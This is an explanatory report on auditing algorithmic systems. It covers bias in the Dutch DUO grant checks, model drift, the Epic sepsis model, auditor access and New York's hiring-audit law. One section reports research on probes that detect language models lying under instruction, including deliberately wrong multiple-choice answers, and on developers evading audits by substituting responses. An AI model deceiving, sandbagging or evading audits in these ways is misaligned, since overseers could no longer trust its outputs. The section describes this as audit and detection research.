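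Staff choices added more bias than the points did, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed most of the disparity. Among students the system had labelled high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials' prejudice was responsible. It suggested that work instructions, such as a rule exempting student housing from visits, might have contributed, but the cause was outside the scope of its study.

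The results for 2019 are less clear. Students with a non-European background were 3.6 times as likely to be chosen but 0.9 times as likely to get a high-risk label, partly because many of them fell into an "unknown" category. The two years also cover different populations, because by 2019 most new students in higher education could no longer get the grant.

Algorithm Audit ran no significance tests on these figures because they cover every recipient on the chosen dates. That is reasonable for a claim about what DUO did in those years, and chance could hardly explain a sixfold difference among 2,810 students. Errors in the data are a bigger concern, because the counts by risk category add up to 3,180 students chosen in 2014, not 2,810. The exact ratios are therefore somewhat uncertain.

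The audit also could not establish whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO checked them more, so it found more misuse among them, and the random samples were too small to give an independent answer.

In November 2024 the education minister decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that DUO had imposed through this process between 2012 and June 2023. The minister's letter to parliament, Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), estimates that this affects 10,000 students and will cost just over €47 million in refunds, plus €14 million to carry them out. A court had already thrown out DUO's evidence in one case because the selection was discriminatory. According to the letter, the linked data suggest a stronger distortion than PwC's study did, although the methods are not directly comparable.

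Refunds began in September 2025 and should finish in 2028, according to a later letter, Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026). The government is also offering damages of €2,000 plus interest to students it penalised, and €500 to about 12,000 others it visited but did not penalise. It accepts that some of the money will go to people who did break the rules. The university news site Cursor's *State Commission* reports that in 2026 a Dutch state commission cited the case when it advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services.

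### The EU rule on sensitive data

DUO could have looked for this bias years earlier if it had known its students' origins, but European data protection law restricts the use of such data. Ethnic origin, health and religion are among the "special categories" of data that organisations generally may not process without a specific exemption. Sex and age are not special categories, so an auditor can usually compare women with men more easily than one ethnic group with another.

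*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the AI Act's original exemption for detecting bias, which covered only providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new *Article 4a* lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data "to the extent strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. According to the law firm Cooley, the exemption now also covers other AI systems.

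The European Commission had proposed a looser test, but the EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026, as the National Law Review reports, and the Parliament and Council restored strict necessity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the safeguards, which include considering synthetic or non-sensitive data first, replacing names with codes, restricting access, limiting onward sharing and deleting the data in good time. The amendment permits bias detection but adds no duty beyond the one in Article 10.

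For the hiring tool, synthetic applications could show whether changing a name changes the score, but not how often real applicants from each ethnic group pass. A provider therefore has a good argument that it needs real data to calculate an impact ratio by ethnicity. It should write that argument down before it collects the data, and keep the counts for each group after deleting the individual records, so a later auditor can at least recalculate the ratios and their intervals.

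## Checking that performance stays stable after the audit

The audit result for version 3.2 of the hiring tool covers people who applied between January and June 2026. An employer who still relies on it the following spring is assuming that nothing important has changed. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), an article on medical prediction, argues that every model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one. Audit results also go out of date, sometimes within weeks.

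### What to track

Auditors usually track discrimination, calibration and error rates. Discrimination here means how well the scores separate suitable applicants from unsuitable ones, not unfair treatment. Auditors usually measure it with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen suitable applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

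The AUC can stay the same while the tool gets worse in practice. Suppose an update added ten points to every score. The applicants would keep their order, so the AUC would not change. But a score of 70 would now mean what 60 used to mean, so if the pass mark stayed the same, more applicants who are unsuitable would pass.

Something similar happened to a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which patients will go into hospital or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) tracks the score for more than 7 million veterans between 2016 and 2021. The AUC was stable, and the average predicted risk was 3.7% in both the first year and the last. But the share of patients who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so by the last year the score overstated the risk. Among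 the tenth of patients with the highest scores, precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

Auditors also need each measure by subgroup. A stable average can conceal drift in vulnerable groups, as *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, points out. If 60% of suitable applicants are men, a rise in their true positive rate from 67% to 73% would exactly offset a fall from 67% to 58% for women, and the overall rate would stay at 67%.

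### What can change

The inputs may change. If the employer starts advertising on a student website, applicants will be younger and less experienced, though a given score may still mean the same thing. Sometimes only the measurement changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new lender that runs a credit check on everybody for marketing. A model that treats frequent checks as a warning sign will then rate every customer as riskier, even though none of them has become riskier.

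The relation between inputs and outcomes may also change. Suppose the employer moves its customer service from telephone to written chat. The same kinds of people apply and get the same scores, but experience in a call centre no longer predicts who will do well. The employer can detect this change only by checking how well the people it hires do the job.

The model itself may also change, because the provider retrains it or another company replaces the language model that reads the CVs. An auditor who can't compare the model files can keep a fixed set of old applications and score them again later. Language models vary a little from run to run, so the auditor has to score each application several times. If the scores differ by more than this ordinary variation, the system has changed.

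Using a model can also change the outcomes that auditors judge it by. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how doctors act on a prediction to prevent the predicted outcome. If they succeed, a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records, and a useful model appears to get worse.

### Testing on later data and at other sites

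Developers often split their records at random into training and test files. Both files cover the same years and the same clients, so the test cannot show how well the model will work in later years or for new clients. An auditor can check this through temporal validation, which tests the model on people from a later period than the training data, and external validation, which tests it somewhere else, such as at an employer that supplied none of the original records.

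Temporal validation of the hiring tool is slow, because the employer learns how a recruit has done only at the six-month review. Its results are also uncertain when there are few recruits. With 100 hires in each of two years, a fall in precision from 80% to 74% could easily be due to chance.

### The population stability index

Lenders have the same problem, since a bank may wait a year to find out who has defaulted. As du Pisanie and colleagues explain, banks fill the gap by checking whether current customers still resemble those on whose records they built the model. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The auditor divides the scores into bands and adds up, over all the bands,

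(actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected),

where "expected" is a band's share of people at the time of the audit and "actual" is its share now. Suppose a quarter of the hiring tool's applicants fell into each of four bands at the audit, and the top band starts at the threshold of 60. A year later, the scores are lower:

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
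| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln 1.6 = 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln 1.2 = 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.8 = 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln 0.4 = 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

Rules of thumb differ on whether 0.23 is a large change. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) quotes an industry rule under which values from 0.10 to 0.25 are a "moderate change" and only higher values require action. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, counts anything above 0.2 as significant.

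Ba objects that neither 0.10 nor 0.25 has a statistical basis, because the index also depends on the number of people and bands. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by *nm*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. With four bands, this product exceeds 7.81 by chance only 5% of the time. That threshold corresponds to an index of 0.016 for two samples of 1,000 people and roughly 0.31 for two samples of 50. An index of 0.23 is therefore far too large to be chance with the larger samples, but could well be chance with the smaller ones.

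The approximation is less reliable in small samples. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, recommend at least 400 people in the smaller sample. In their simulations with 200 people in each sample, the test detected a real shift only 32% of the time. In very large samples, the test detects shifts too small to matter.

Even a large and statistically significant index does not show that the tool has become less accurate, because the index is calculated from scores alone and accuracy also depends on outcomes. The tool originally passed 250 of 1,000 applicants, 200 of them suitable, and rejected 100 suitable people. Suppose suitable people made up 4%, 12%, 24% and 80% of the four bands, from lowest to highest, and these shares have not changed. After the shift, the tool passes 100 of every 1,000 applicants, 80 of them suitable, and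 rejects 900, 100 of them suitable. Precision is still 80%, and the share of correct decisions has risen from 85% to 88%. However, the tool now rejects 56% of suitable applicants, up from 33%, because a larger share of them fall in the lower bands.

Performance can also fall while the index stays low, for example when the job changes. If each band still holds a quarter of the applicants, the index is exactly 0, even if the share of suitable people in the top band has dropped from 80% to 40%. A high value is therefore a reason to investigate, but a low value is weak evidence that performance is stable. The index can also miss changes in two inputs that push the final score in opposite directions, so an auditor should calculate it for the main inputs as well.

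### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a model that did worse in outside tests is Epic Systems' sepsis model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They compared the model's scores before the onset of sepsis with patient outcomes for 38,455 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested,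 the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Much of the gap came from the definition of the outcome. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when doctors intervened, so its test partly credited the model for flagging cases that doctors had already noticed. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. According to TechTarget, Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as hospitals should before using it, and had chosen a threshold that flagged too many patients.

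Later studies showed that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on when and where it is used. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% in the three weeks before a health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after. The team did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Although the alert rate more than doubled, the stability index for this shift is only about 0.10 when calculated with two bands, alert and no alert. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained.

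The original model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it expected. Precision at these thresholds ranged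 from 13% to 26%.

The hospitals were already using the new version during the study, so its alerts may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that counted towards a diagnosis of sepsis. That would make the model look better than it is. Recorded sepsis did not rise significantly, which makes a large effect less likely.

The method an auditor uses to evaluate a model's scores can affect measured performance as much as the choice of hospital. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy of the second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 when they took the highest relevant score for each stay, but 0.62 when they evaluated the scores hour by hour. If one audit used the first method and the next used the second, performance would appear to have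 fallen sharply even though the model hadn't changed. The overall figure also hid weaker performance in patients over 69, for whom the AUC per stay was only 0.75.

### A fairness audit repeated after a year

Unlike hospitals running the sepsis model, companies that use a language model over the internet often don't know which version they are using, because the provider can change or withdraw the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long a fairness audit of such models stays accurate.

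Facchini asked language models to act as investors. Each request contained a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, and the model decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their universities and their names, which signalled gender and origin. Every run covered 216 combinations, each repeated 25 times, for 5,400 requests. Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026 and six in October 2026, the last time with six different pitches, for a total of 248,400 requests over 13 months.

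Three of the four original models became unavailable before the second round, all within nine months of the first audit. On 14 May 2026, Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model, withdrew it from the service Facchini used. Mistral retired its model on 31 May, and Google shut down its model on 1 June. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was still available under the same name, and OpenAI has since announced that it will shut the model down in January 2027.

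The results for gpt-4.1 changed, although Facchini sent identical text both times. The table gives each effect as the difference in average investment divided by the standard deviation, so 0 means no difference.

| Effect on the amount invested by gpt-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university rather than another | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder rather than male | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
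| French name rather than white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university rather than US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university rather than US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. Facchini tested nine effects together, and the overall pattern differed by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, which allows for the small number of names and the nine comparisons. The five-week repeat showed no detectable change, which suggests the differences over the year were larger than the model's usual variation.

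This suggests a silent change, but the evidence comes from one model, and the 2025 responses don't record which model produced them. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or substituted another.

The replacement models also favoured founders from elite universities. That preference appeared in all 16 runs of the basic pitch and, in October, in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch after correction for multiple tests, but its size and form varied. With DeepSeek's new model, the gap in the share of founders who got funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amount that funded founders received fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported an improvement. Three of the four comparisons between old and new models span a year, so they mix the effect of the new model with the effect of time.

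In Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1, the same effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so can't rule out that the rise was noise.

Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, and the stated notice periods were in documents that the companies can edit at any time.

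| Company | Stated notice before it retires a standard model | Notice in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Not known |

None of these periods covers a year. Providers can also redirect a model's name to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and announced this in its changelog but not in the model's responses. Customers who didn't read the changelog could have kept relying on an audit of a model they no longer used.

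The study has further limits. Facchini developed the theory behind it after collecting the first two rounds of data, did not check how people perceive the founders' names, and coded the documents alone with help from a language model. The study covers one task, and Facchini does not claim that favouring elite universities is unfair. These limits do not affect the finding that three of the four models became unavailable. A company that runs an openly available model on its own computers avoids this problem because it decides when to change the model.

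### When to audit again

The simplest rule is to audit every year, and New York City's hiring audits are valid for one year. The cost is predictable, a year is long enough to observe outcomes, and the auditor may find slow changes that nobody announced. Kolla and colleagues found little drift in the veterans' risk score between 2016 and 2018, so yearly checks would have been enough in that period. They would have been much too infrequent for the sepsis alerts in 2020, and they are much too infrequent for language models that last nine months.

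Facchini instead recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, with providers required to announce changes and record in every response which version produced it. Audits would then take place when the old evidence stops applying. But a new version doesn't always behave differently, and a full audit of every update would be expensive, given that gemini-3.7-flash was less than two months old when Google redirected it. Somebody also has to notice the change. A rule based only on model changes wouldn't trigger an audit when a new kind of applicant appears or the job changes.

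Continuous monitoring is the fastest of the three. Kolla and colleagues want hospitals to have real-time alerts as well as regular audits. An organisation can track inputs and scores every day at little cost. However, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) warns that these indirect checks may miss clinically important changes, while direct checks need outcomes that may not be available. Running more tests also produces more false alarms.

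Small organisations also have too little data for frequent fairness checks. The employer in the audit of version 3.2 has about 67 female and 100 male applicants a month. At the same pass rates, the 95% interval for a single month's impact ratio would run from 0.44 to 1.35, which is too wide to be useful. The employer could pool data from several months, but it would then take longer to detect a change.

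The organisation usually does its own monitoring, so monitoring is better at showing when a new audit is due than at replacing one. For the hiring tool, the employer could score a fixed set of old applications every week and calculate the stability index every quarter. The auditor could then specify that the verdict also expires if the job changes, the old applications get different scores, or the index passes a limit the auditor set in advance.

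## What access an auditor needs

Most of the checks described so far need material that only the provider or the employer can supply, such as the clients' original files or the log of scores. An auditor who gets less of this material can still do some of the checks, but has to draw narrower conclusions.

### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (or parameters) and its activations, the values it calculates while producing an answer. "Outside-the-box" access covers source code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. The table shows what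 each kind could contribute to an audit of the hiring tool.

| What the auditor gets | Data lineage | Subgroup fairness | Performance stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Almost nothing | Selection rates, if the auditor knows the groups; error rates, with true outcomes as well | Whether old applications still get the same decisions |
| Scores or probabilities | Little more | Calibration, with true outcomes; results at other thresholds | The stability index; the AUC, with true outcomes |
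| Activations and weights | Whether the model in use came out of the recorded training run | Whether the model's internal values reveal an applicant's sex | Whether the model has changed |
| Source code | How the provider cleaned and split the data | Which inputs and rules can affect a score | What changed between versions |
| Training data | Whether the records match the clients' files | Which groups are missing or have lower labels | A baseline for comparison with current applicants |
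| Documents and staff | Permission to use the data; reasons for deletions | Who chose the metric; what internal tests found | Dates of updates; plans to retrain |

An auditor can't determine how a model behaves from its training data and code. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the training method and settings. They conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model. With query access, an auditor can test the model before launch, try unusual inputs, and reuse the same test after the provider replaces the model.

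However, auditors can't learn from queries why developers made their choices. Around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public didn't learn of this until 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the formula might have made Facebook justify or drop it.

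### The argument that outputs are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can't support a rigorous audit on their own. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. The auditor can't examine the parts of the system separately either. If the hiring tool adjusted its scores after the model produced them, the auditor could not tell whether the model itself was biased. And a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

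An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most, and so search for failures more efficiently. The internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. Black-box tests can only accumulate examples in which it doesn't. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal values would be stronger evidence, though the researchers acknowledge that methods for reading these values are still imperfect.

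Much of their evidence comes from image classifiers and language models. A hiring tool made of a few decision trees is much simpler, and an auditor might be able to read the whole model. They also disagree with Cen and Alur less than it seems, because Cen and Alur describe black-box access as a minimum and accept that some audits need more.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies object that wider access could expose trade secrets and personal data, or let someone steal a model and misuse it. While lobbying over the EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, which Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. But the companies' concern is reasonable, and some laws allow for it. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy law does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their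 risk assessments.

Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. Auditors can work at the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. They can also use a remote interface that runs their tests without releasing the weights, or develop the tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. Contracts can require confidentiality, as in financial auditing. Zero-knowledge proofs reveal even less, but they require a lot of computation for large models.

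Remote interfaces still need work. Some of a model's internal values could let an outsider reconstruct its weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular access requests. Companies may also refuse access because an audit could expose poor performance and create legal liability, and better security would not address those concerns.

### An experiment with access, data and computing power

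In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared how much more access, more queries and more computing power each help an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor in three tasks. They varied the probe's access, the number of queries and the probe's size, and ran each combination 64 times.

| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting substituted responses | Detecting lies |
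|---|---|---|---|
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers trained on synthetic data | 1,500 small classifiers trained on synthetic data | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Question for the probe | How much do average predictions differ between two groups? | Did the developer report the response to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Amount of data | Between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate | At most 1,400 queries to each model | From 100 up to 3,000 recorded conversations with each model |
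| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Access expanded from the output alone to the score or probabilities behind it, and then to the network's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output). The probe started with the layers nearest the output.

Access to the internals did little to improve estimates of the fairness gap. It reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where a gap of 1 means that one group always passes and the other never does. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can already see. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with probes of at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Larger probes may have helped partly because of the study's design, which required the probe to learn a comparison that a human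 auditor could make with a simple formula.

In the second task, the developer cheats by reporting the model's decision on a substitute input. For example, it might receive a test application from a woman and report the decision on a similar application from a man. Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes that closely resembled the original input but received the opposite decision with about the same confidence. A probe with access only to decisions had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Adding the raw score raised the AUC by an average of 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The resulting average was still only about 0.69, though the weakest probes pulled it down. For probes with more than the decisions, additional queries helped up to about 100 per model. When the developer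 did not match the confidence, the raw score was enough to detect nearly every substitution.

For the third task, the researchers used recorded conversations in which a language model judged whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instructions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, the AUC was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 reached with 100 conversations and one layer. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, it was 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUC by at most 0.035.

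Using only the text of the reply, the AUC was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma. Mistral's model was also the only one for which deeper layers kept helping and extra conversations could make up for missing access.

These results transferred poorly to other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject or giving a false self-description. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the models lied by deliberately choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, the AUC was 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model. More training data often made the transfer slightly worse. The probes may have learned to recognise signs of an instruction to lie rather than lying in general. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing should therefore specify which kinds of lie it has detected before.

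The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, so the figures may not carry over to commercial systems. The finding about fairness gaps is easier to generalise because the reason for it doesn't depend on the model's size. But it covers only measuring a gap. An auditor looking for the cause may still need the code and training data.

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules on audits specify access, data and computing power together, since more of one can sometimes compensate for less of another. Extra queries also create risks for the company, because outsiders can use them to extract training data or train a rival model. Without rules on access, the company can set the limits, and the outside investigators of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents could not query the main model involved.

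### Aggregated, anonymised and individual-level data

If more data is the best way to measure a fairness gap, the quality of that data matters. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending among 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and the other predicting who had public health insurance among 221,702 people in New York State. For each model, it measured racial gaps on a full audit dataset, made the data worse in various ways, and checked how often the new estimates stayed within the original 95% interval. It also created versions of both cases with much larger gaps.

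The simplest form of access was a table of counts of true and false positives and negatives for each group. To protect privacy, the researchers added random noise to the counts using differential privacy, in which a smaller value of the setting ε means more noise. With the full dataset and ε = 0.5, every estimate stayed within the original interval. The noise at that setting has a standard deviation of about three people per count, which hardly matters in a large dataset. It could matter for the hiring tool, because three more successful women would have changed the verdict on version 3.2.

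With only counts, the auditor can't investigate further or check that the organisation counted correctly. That requires individual records, ideally with the model's predictions. If the records come without predictions, an auditor who knows how the developer built the model can train a copy and audit that. The table gives the share of estimates that stayed within the original interval. Except in the last row, each share is averaged over the two models and both sizes of gap.

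| Problem with the individual records | With the model's predictions | With a copy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor gets only 30% of the records | 68% | 68% |
| 1% of important values are missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
| The records are synthetic | 0–7% | 0–8% |

An estimate that falls outside the interval doesn't always change the conclusion, but small samples sometimes reversed it. When the reoffending model was really biased against Black people by 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, suggested a bias against white people. When the gap was large, leaving out an important input made it look smaller. An auditor who doesn't know the full list of inputs may not notice that one is missing.

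Synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble real ones, were the least reliable. One generator, PrivBayes, made every model look fair, however large the real gap was. Under the EU's new Article 4a, a provider must consider synthetic data before using sensitive data, and this result gives it a strong argument that synthetic data may not be enough. Both simulations used models with yes-or-no predictions, and the researchers created the large gaps artificially, so the exact percentages may differ elsewhere.

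### What published code can and cannot reveal

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that selects posts for its users' timelines. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, ignoring code that the current system never calls. What they could learn depended on what X had included in the release.

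| What X published | Example | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and its values | Posts more than 48 hours old drop out before ranking | The exact rule |
| The rule without the values in use | 30 ranking weights, all set to 0.0 by default | Which reactions could affect a post's rank, but not how much |
| Only a call to an outside service | Labels from Grok, X's language model | That a post can get a "spam" label, but not why |
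| Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts | That X keeps such a list |

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where working code depended on something X had not published. The unpublished parts included the ranking models, Grok's instructions and the settings that switch features on or off.

Readers could still learn some things from the code. In 2023 it multiplied the scores of accounts with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer applies those multipliers, but the checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, and the code doesn't show whether it raises or lowers a post's rank. Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations. The published code is consistent with that, but X could use the stored labels in systems it hasn't published.

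Old code can also mislead an auditor. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in files from 2023 that X's 2025 system no longer uses. If they hadn't checked this, they would have reported gaps in features that no longer run. Outsiders can't confirm that the published code is what X runs. The audit also doesn't cover the rewritten version that X published in January 2026.

The hiring tool's source code would have similar limits. An auditor could use it to find the step that deletes incomplete rows, but not to learn the threshold each employer chose or how many women the tool rejected. That would also require the settings and logs.

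### Samples drawn by the auditor and data fixed in advance

An organisation that picks its own evidence can pass an audit it should fail. In the audit of version 3.2, the tool passed 85 of 400 women and 165 of 600 men, an impact ratio of 0.77. If the employer had left 14 rejected women out of the log, the women's selection rate would have risen to 85/386 ≈ 22.0% and the ratio to just over 0.80.

To find those women, the auditor has to start from a source that the employer did not prepare for the audit, such as the confirmation emails that applicants received, and trace forwards to the log, as in a lineage check. If the auditor picks 300 of the 1,000 confirmations at random and looks for each person in the log, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one of the 14. Comparing the totals is quicker, but it would miss the problem if the employer had replaced the missing records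 with invented ones.

The employer should also freeze the data before it learns which tests the auditor will run. It can export the whole log and give the auditor a hash of the file, so that the auditor can detect any later change. The auditor then picks the sample and decides on any additional comparisons. The employer already knows the main criterion, but not which 300 people the auditor will trace or whether it will look separately at, say, women over 50 who applied in March. A hash can't show that the log was complete when the employer exported it, so the auditor still needs the confirmation emails.

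The same approach works for tests of the model. The provider first commits to a model file, and the auditor then writes applications that the provider has never seen. Ideally the auditor also runs the file, so the provider cannot substitute responses. If the provider insists on running it, the auditor can submit the applications through an ordinary customer's account, mixed with real ones. The provider may recognise test applications from earlier audits, so the auditor should write new ones each time.

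## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021. Since July 2023, the law has required employers in the city to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Employers must publish the results, so outsiders can examine what the auditors did.

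### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to help an employer decide whom to hire or promote. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), counts screening as such a decision, so a tool that only sorts applications can be covered. A tool that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply is not covered, because those people haven't applied for a job.

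The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, it does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached on other grounds. The hiring tool with a threshold of 60 would count, because recruiters never see anyone who scores lower. If recruiters read every application and gave the score no more weight than experience or references, the law would probably not cover the same software.

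A covered tool needs a new audit every year. The employer is responsible for the audit, although the tool's provider may arrange it. The auditor must not work for the employer or provider, have a direct financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. The employer must publish a summary on its website with these figures, the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

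Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking the law, though it may be breaking other anti-discrimination laws. In theory, according to Wright and colleagues, job seekers can use the published results to decide where to apply, which gives employers and providers a reason to choose fairer tools. This depends on job seekers finding and understanding the audit.

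### Scoring against the median and the 2% exclusion

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor reports a "scoring rate" instead of a selection rate. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cutoff because employers set their own thresholds.

Whether an auditor uses selection rates or scoring rates can change the impact ratio. Version 3.2 of the hiring tool had an impact ratio of 0.77 at the employer's threshold of 60. Suppose the median score was 48, and 305 of the 600 men and 195 of the 400 women scored above it. The scoring rates would be 50.8% and 48.8%, so an auditor who treated the software as a scoring tool would report a ratio of 0.96. The ratios would differ because women were almost as likely as men to score above the median but less likely to meet the employer's higher threshold.

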